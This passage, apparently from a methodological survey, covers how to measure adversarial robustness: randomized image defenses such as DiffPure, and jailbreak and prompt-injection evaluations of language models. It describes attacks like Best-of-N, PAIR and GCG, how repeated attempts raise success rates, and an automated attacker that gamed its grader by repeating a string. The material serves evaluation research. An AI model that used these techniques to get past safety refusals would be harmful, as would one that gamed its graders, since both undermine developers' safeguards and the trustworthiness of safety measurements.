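This is the same kind of inequality as for pooling, with noise patterns in place of test images. The left-hand side applies to an attacker who must choose an image before the model draws its noise, and the right-hand side applies to one who knows the noise. This protection disappears quickly if the attacker can retry. In the example with two patterns, 20 attempts with the same image all fail to cause an error only about once in a million cases.

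Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a randomized defense also test a deterministic version. Evaluators can then check gradient attacks by brute force, testing a grid of points in a one- to six-dimensional slice of the space of permitted changes. If the grid finds adversarial images that PGD misses in the same slice, that is another sign of gradient masking. Of the images that any of the paper's methods broke, one run of PGD broke 63% and the grid broke 95% on the k-winners-take-all defense, compared with 92% and 98% on an undefended model. Randomized smoothing can come with a proof of robustness, but the proof relies on fresh random samples, so it no longer holds once the noise is fixed.

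### Re-evaluations of DiffPure

The original evaluation of DiffPure reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Back-propagating through every cleaning step takes more memory than most machines have, so Nie and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method, which relies on a numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method with ordinary back-propagation through a shorter version of the cleaning process. Under the same type of attack, PGD with EOT, accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with back-propagation through the shorter process.

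They also ran AutoAttack with the better gradients, which left DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy, almost 17 points more than PGD with EOT did. They recommend PGD with EOT over AutoAttack for purification defenses. It is unusual for one tuned attack to beat a standard ensemble by this much, and the ensemble's treatment of randomness is a likely cause.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, computed the full gradient with gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recalculating intermediate results. The table compares re-evaluations of DiffPure that used PGD with averaged gradients, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

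| Evaluation | Steps | Gradient samples per step | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 20 | 10 | 1,024 | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues | 200 | 20 | 1,024 | 48.93% |
| Lee and Kim, smaller classifier | 200 | 20 | 512 | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim, larger classifier | 200 | 20 | 512 | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | 200 | 20 | 512 | 45.83% |
| Li and colleagues | 200 | 40 | 512 | 45.64% |
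| Li and colleagues | 400 | 20 | 512 | 46.16% |

Li and colleagues present their result as an improvement on Lee and Kim's 51.13%, but Lee and Kim had also reported 46.84% with a smaller classifier. The sampling margin on 512 images is about 4 points at these accuracies, so the three teams broadly agree that DiffPure's robust accuracy is near or below 50% when the attacker has one attempt.

Doubling the number of gradient samples or steps changed Li and colleagues' result by less than the variation between their runs. This suggests that noisy gradients no longer limit the attack at 20 samples, but it doesn't rule out a weakness shared by all attacks that follow the average gradient.

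These evaluations take a lot of computation. With DiffPure's 100 cleaning steps, 200 attack steps and 20 gradient samples, Li and colleagues call the diffusion model 400,000 times per image. With five cleaning steps, the computation is comparable to AutoAttack's. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics cards to test 1,024 larger images, each 224 by 224 pixels. Evaluators therefore have a strong incentive to use fewer gradient samples. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) compares its new purification method with earlier ones using five samples per step, a quarter of the number in the strongest tests of DiffPure. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) still describes such defenses as particularly difficult to evaluate, because of their randomness and the computation that full gradients require.

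Lee and Kim report the mean accuracy over five runs and Li and colleagues attacked the model three times, so their figures describe an attacker with one attempt per image. With 45.83% average accuracy on one run, accuracy against an attacker who resubmits each image ten times could be anywhere from 0.04%, if the model were equally unreliable on every attacked image, to 45.83%, if it always gave the same answer to the same image. Per-image failure rates would determine where in this range it falls, without any further attacks.

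Voting could reduce the effect of resubmission by making the model's answers more consistent. When Lee and Kim combined predictions from 40 purification runs, clean accuracy rose by 8.17 points at one noise setting, while robust accuracy stayed about the same. Voting corrected occasional random errors on ordinary images but didn't help on images that the attack had already made unreliable.

### Choosing a measure

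The right measure depends on whether the threat model allows retries and on what the attacker knows about the noise:

| The attacker | What to report |
|---|---|
| Has one attempt per input | Failure rate of the chosen candidate on fresh runs |
| Has up to N attempts and needs one success | Any-of-N success, with unaltered inputs submitted equally often |
| Knows or can predict the noise | Pooled robust accuracy with that noise fixed |

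N should come from the threat model, not from the number of attacks in the ensemble. A service that locks an account after 5 failed attempts gives the attacker an N of 5 per account, whether the evaluator ran 3 attacks or 30. An attacker who can repeatedly query a language model that samples a new answer each time may have an N in the thousands.

With no limit on attempts, any-of-N success approaches 100% for every input with a failure rate p above zero, including most unaltered inputs on some defenses. The metric then no longer distinguishes between models, and the average number of attempts needed, 1/p, is more informative. An attacker needs about 10 attempts for an input that fails 10% of the time and about 1,000 for one that fails 0.1% of the time.

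Returning the same answer to the same input doesn't always stop an attacker from retrying. If the model chooses its noise based on the input, the attacker can change one pixel slightly and get new noise. Using the same noise for every input prevents this, but then the attacker may learn the noise and optimize against it.

Papers that describe a general-purpose defense without specifying a particular attacker can report both the fresh-run failure rate and a curve of any-of-N success against N. Readers can then look up the result for the number of attempts their own attackers would have.

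## Language models: many attacks, many samples, imperfect graders

Evaluators attack language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak test, they try to make a model comply with a harmful request that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection test, they hide instructions in the data that an agent (a language model that can use tools such as email) reads while working for its user, and check whether the agent follows them. They usually report an attack success rate for both. The input-by-attack table still applies, with one row per harmful request or, for prompt injection, one row per pair of user task and injected goal.

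The table is harder to interpret than for image classifiers. There is usually no perturbation budget, so the threat model must limit something else, such as the number of attempts. The model normally samples its answers at random, like a randomized defense. A grader must also decide whether each answer counts as a successful attack, which is often a matter of judgement.

### Three things that one success rate can pool

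An evaluator can attack a request with several methods, try several prompt variants per method, and sample several answers to each variant. With 4 methods, 10 variants and 5 answers, the model gives 200 answers to one request. If a single harmful answer is enough to count the request as broken, the attack success rate depends heavily on these three numbers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) notes that extra attempts raise the rate even if no single attempt becomes more effective.

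Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that "attack success rate" sounds like the share of attacks that succeed, but usually means the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a test of prompt injection, ran seven templates on each of 130 pairs of task and goal, for 910 trials, and counted a pair as broken if any template worked. If 26 trials succeeded, each on a different pair, the success rate would be 20% of pairs but 2.9% of trials.

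### Pooling attack methods and settings

The per-example rule came to language models directly from work on images. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test of prompt injection, has 629 pairs of user task and injected goal. When several attacks are run, *AgentDojo* counts a pair as broken if any of them succeeds, citing Carlini's critique of DEEPSEC for this rule. On GPT-4o, the best version of the strongest of four injection templates succeeded on 47.7% of pairs. Choosing the most effective template for each pair raised success by "another 10%", probably meaning 10 percentage points.

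*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) compares an attack's success rate at its best single setting with its pooled rate across all settings. The tests used small open models and 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. PAIR ran with three templates and up to three rounds of refinement, and bijection learning ran with 36 combinations of two parameters. The PAIR figures below are for three rounds. The last column gives the pooled rate expected if the settings broke requests independently, calculated from their separate success rates.

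| Attack and model | Best single setting | Pooled | Pooled if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 100% | over 99% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 85% | 96% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 43% | 64% |

The gap between the best setting and the pool is 18 to 33 points, compared with a median of 0.02 points for AutoAttack on image classifiers. Reporting only the best attack therefore understates vulnerability far more for language models than for image classifiers.

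Maple and colleagues conclude that the settings are complementary, meaning they break different requests. The last column suggests a weaker conclusion, because in four of the five rows the settings overlap more than independent attacks would, as expected if some requests are easier to break than others. Some of the pool's advantage over the best setting may also come from extra attempts. Each of the 36 bijection settings produced one answer per request, so the pool had 36 chances and the best setting had one. Running the best setting 36 times per request would have shown how much the variety of settings added.

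They also propose measuring how typical the best setting is by dividing the difference between the best and mean success rates by the best rate. For bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B this is 0.84, but 24 of the 36 settings never succeeded on that model. Leaving them out lowers the measure to 0.52 without changing the pooled rate. Like any average over attacks, the measure depends on how many useless ones the evaluator includes.

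*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) compares three kinds of attack on the same prompt injection scenarios. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded on none of them, an automated search succeeded on 69%, and human contestants together succeeded on all of them. The human result pools attempts from more than 500 people, who could submit as many as they liked. Against a defense called MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any one of six models.

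The share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a defense. With the PromptGuard filter, 23.8% of submissions against one model succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter probably did not make the model that much easier to attack. The contest rewarded the shortest successful input, so contestants had a reason to keep submitting small variations after their first success, which may have inflated the share.

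### More answers or more variants

Repeated attempts became a standard attack with *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which tries random variations of a prompt until one succeeds or the budget runs out. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the number of prompt variants (N) from the number of answers sampled per variant (M). An evaluator can collect 100 answers by sampling 100 variants once each or one variant 100 times, and the results can differ.

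Suppose variant v succeeds with probability p(v) on each answer, and the average over all variants is p̄. If the evaluator draws T variants at random and samples each once, the chance that all T answers fail is (1 − p̄)^T. If they draw one variant and sample it T times, the chance is the average of (1 − p(v))^T, which is never smaller:

average over v of (1 − p(v))^T ≥ (1 − p̄)^T

For example, suppose one variant in ten always works and the others never do. Ten answers to one random variant include a success 10% of the time, while one answer to each of ten random variants includes a success 65% of the time. If all variants work equally well, the two approaches give the same result. This fits the tests in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, where sampling several answers per variant did not make the attack more efficient, according to *Escaping Alignment*. More answers to a fixed prompt still help,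 but less than answers to new variants.

Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 generation settings, on two Llama 2 models. The chance that a single answer succeeded stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the answers are). The chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance. A test with one answer per request would have missed the difference between most of these settings.

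### Predicting success at larger budgets

Evaluators can't always afford thousands of attempts, so they may want to predict the result from a smaller test. As with randomized defenses, the average success rate per answer is not enough for this. The table shows three invented sets of requests with the same 1% success rate on a single attempt:

| Attempts | Every request breaks 1% of the time | Rates vary between requests | Half never break, rates vary for the rest |
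|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 50.3% | 33.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91.0% | 47.7% |

The second set uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. If the per-request rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, and B is the beta function, the expected success rate after N attempts is:

1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

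With α = 1 and β = 99, this simplifies to N / (99 + N). The third set gives half of the requests a rate of zero and uses β = 49 for the rest.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied this kind of model to real attacks with up to 100 attempts. Many requests never broke, so the model needed an extra group with a rate of zero. It still fitted badly, because the remaining requests split into some that broke on almost every attempt and others that broke rarely.

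Researchers also disagree about how attack success grows with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) fitted power laws to the Best-of-N results for models from several developers, except Llama 3 8B. *Escaping Alignment* reports that success does not follow a clean power law, and that an apparent speed-up at large N may come from limited dataset size. Until this is settled, a rate measured at 100 attempts is weak evidence about the rate at 10,000.

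It is safer to measure several budgets directly. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates for Best-of-N at six budgets. On Llama 2 7B:

| Attempts | Undefended | Defense RT | Defense CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 91.4% | 40.7% | 17.3% |
| 2,400 | 96.3% | 53.3% | 19.2% |
| 4,800 | 98.0% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| 7,200 | 98.0% | 58.0% | 22.0% |

The curve for RT is almost flat after 4,800 attempts, which suggests that this attack rarely or never breaks the remaining requests. But the smallest budget is 1,200 attempts, so these figures don't show how often an attacker would succeed with only 10 attempts before a service blocks the account. Also reporting the rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts would cover attackers with small budgets as well as large ones.

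### False alarms add up

With a language model, a 0 in the table may only mean that the grader made a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags some harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the any-of-N formula gives the chance that it flags a safe request at least once:

| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
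| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |

If its errors are independent, a grader with a 1% error rate would report that about 63 of 100 safe requests break within 100 attempts. If the grader always misjudges the same 1% of requests and never the others, the figure stays at 1%. The real effect lies between these extremes and has to be measured. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that grader errors make attacks with many attempts more likely to look stronger than they are.

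Missed successes matter less when an evaluator pools many answers to the same request. Suppose a request produces a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the grader misses half of these. The grader then flags 10% of all answers, and after 100 attempts it has almost certainly flagged at least one. The evaluator should therefore prefer a grader that misses some successes to one that raises false alarms.

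Grader errors can also make equally safe models look different. For one answer per request, let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of successes that the grader catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is:

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

A comparison between two models can be unfair even when the grader is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true attack success rate of 50% and the grader is right on 80% of answers from each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the grader correctly flags 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first model, against 90% and 30% on the second.

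### How far graders disagree

Nguyen and colleagues scored the same kinds of answers with three graders. The first counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows the instructions of StrongREJECT, a grading scheme that checks whether an answer is specific and convincing. All tests used the same 50 requests:

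| Test | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation attack, best of 4 answers | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception, 1 answer | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP, best of 5 answers | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Unaltered requests, 1 answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unaltered requests, best of 100 answers | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The first three rows are attacks, with results averaged over three models, and the last two are for Llama 2 7B alone. The translation attack ranked first of eight attacks under the first two graders and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the answers that Vicuna, one of the three models, gave to this attack and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

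The last two rows show the effects of repetition and grading together. Llama 2 refused every unaltered request when asked once. After 100 answers per request, the success rate was 100%, 80% and 50% according to the three graders, and about 42% according to the researchers' own reading, which they call informal. With 50 requests, the sampling margin is about 14 points. Still, much of the rise from zero seems real, and about half or more of the successes the first grader reported seem to be false alarms.

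In a larger comparison, Beyer and colleagues ran two popular graders on 5,269,564 answers. The two graders' success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, even though the four models in the second comparison all derive from Mistral 7B. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as safety graders and found that apologetic phrasing alone could shift a grader's preference by up to 98%.

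Prompt injection tests can often avoid this problem by using code to check whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. *AgentDojo* does this, partly because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over a model that grades it. But code can still check the wrong thing. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that one of AgentDojo's checks records a successful attack when the agent calls a tool, even if the defense then blocks the call. With enough attempts, the agent may make the call at least once on nearly every task, and the defense would look useless even though it blocked every call. *Render Before Reading* used a stricter check, under which sending money to the wrong account doesn't count as a successful attack.

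### Checking the grader

The most direct remedy is for people to read the answers that the grader flagged. Suppose an evaluator samples 100 answers to each of 100 requests and none of the answers is harmful. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of them produces about 100 false alarms, so a reviewer has to read about 100 answers instead of 10,000. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. The reviewer can also make mistakes, and won't find successes that the grader missed. In the human contest, Nasr and colleagues also had people judge submissions that contestants appealed. This mostly helps with missed successes, since few contestants would appeal a win.

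Many attacks stop on a request as soon as the grader reports a success. If a human reviewer then rejects that success, the request hasn't had its full number of attempts, and a later attempt might have succeeded. The evaluator has to resume the attack where it stopped, or the result will understate the model's vulnerability.

Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose new attacks and defenses check about 100 graded examples by hand. That many checks can catch a grader that fails badly, but they don't justify pooling 100 answers. A grader that makes no mistakes on 100 harmless answers could still have a false alarm rate as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate it would flag 95% of safe requests within 100 attempts. Keeping that figure below 5% requires a false alarm rate below about 0.05%, and showing that a grader meets this limit takes around 6,000 harmless answers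 with no false alarms.

An evaluator who knows the false alarm rate could instead correct the result. Suppose 78 of 100 requests count as broken after 100 attempts, and the grader catches every real break but wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. The corrected rate is then (0.78 − 0.634) / (1 − 0.634), or about 40%. If the false alarm rate is really 0.5%, the same calculation gives 64%. When the number of attempts is large, the correction is therefore useful only if the evaluator has measured the false alarm rate very precisely.

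A second grader can also help. If two graders each wrongly flag 1% of harmless answers, and their errors are independent, both flag the same harmless answer only 0.01% of the time. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one such shared error is about 1%. But graders can share biases, so their errors may not be independent. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that combining the verdicts of several models improved agreement with people but did not remove the sensitivity to wording.

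The grader's error rate can also rise during the attack, because an attack guided by the grader's score tends to find answers that the grader misjudges. Nasr and colleagues saw an automated attacker learn to repeat a string many times, which raised its score without showing anything about the defense. A false alarm rate measured on ordinary answers would underestimate the rate during such an attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a different grader for the final scoring from the one that guided the attack, and acknowledge that they used Qwen3-30B for both in two of their attacks.

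Resubmitting unaltered requests, the control used for randomized defenses, also picks up the grader's false alarms. This control doesn't separate them from real successes that come from repetition, so the evaluator still has to read the flagged answers.

Beyer and colleagues also present the case against demanding too much of graders. Language is ambiguous, no set of rules will cover every case, and automated grading may be the only practical way to score large tests. On this view, the field should keep improving its graders and definitions, as it has been doing. These are good reasons to tolerate some error in single-attempt tests, but weaker ones when hundreds of attempts give the grader more chances to make an error.

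### Comparing one attempt with hundreds

Researchers disagree most sharply over whether they can compare success rates from different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared their own attack, Generation Exploitation, with GCG, a gradient-based attack, on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation, which samples answers under many generation settings, had a success rate of 89%, and GCG had 31%. Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective.

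However, Generation Exploitation sampled 392 answers per request (8 under each of 49 settings) and kept the best, while GCG got only one. A request with a 1% chance of breaking on each attempt would have a 98% chance of breaking at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. They suggest that a fairer test would have scored GCG on 392 of the 500 prompts it generated during its search.

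Chouldechova and colleagues also question published comparisons between jailbreaks and unaltered requests. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts each but gave the unaltered requests only one attempt, which succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled the unaltered requests 50 times at a high temperature, the success rate was 83%, close to the best jailbreak's 88% and well above most of the others.

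The 83% probably overstates harm. The two studies used different graders, and very random answers are the kind that Nguyen and colleagues saw graders mistake for successes. Some of the requests are also harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly broke OpenAI's policy when answered. But these problems affect the jailbreak results too, so the finding still casts doubt on how much the jailbreaks add.

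*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats the number of answers sampled as part of the attack, and argues that an attacker doesn't need a reliable prompt, only the most harmful result for the resources available. On this view, the 89% is a legitimate result for an attacker who can make 392 attempts. This is compatible with the criticism from Chouldechova and colleagues, who object to the comparison and not to repeated sampling.

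Beyer and colleagues want single-attempt and many-attempt results clearly separated, and attacks compared at the same budget or the same success rate. That budget could be counted in attempts or in computation. By their count, GCG with its default settings takes 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request. At 500 tokens per answer, Generation Exploitation's 392 answers take 196,000 forward passes. It therefore had 392 times as many attempts as GCG but used a similar amount of computation by this rough measure.

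The budget that matters is computation for an attacker who can search privately on a copy of the model, and the number of attempts for one who has to use the live service.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the number of answers allowed per request can affect a ranking of attacks. On Vicuna, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer each, and a rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five answers, DeepInception reached 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting each attack's success over a range of answer budgets, which would show where one attack overtakes the other.
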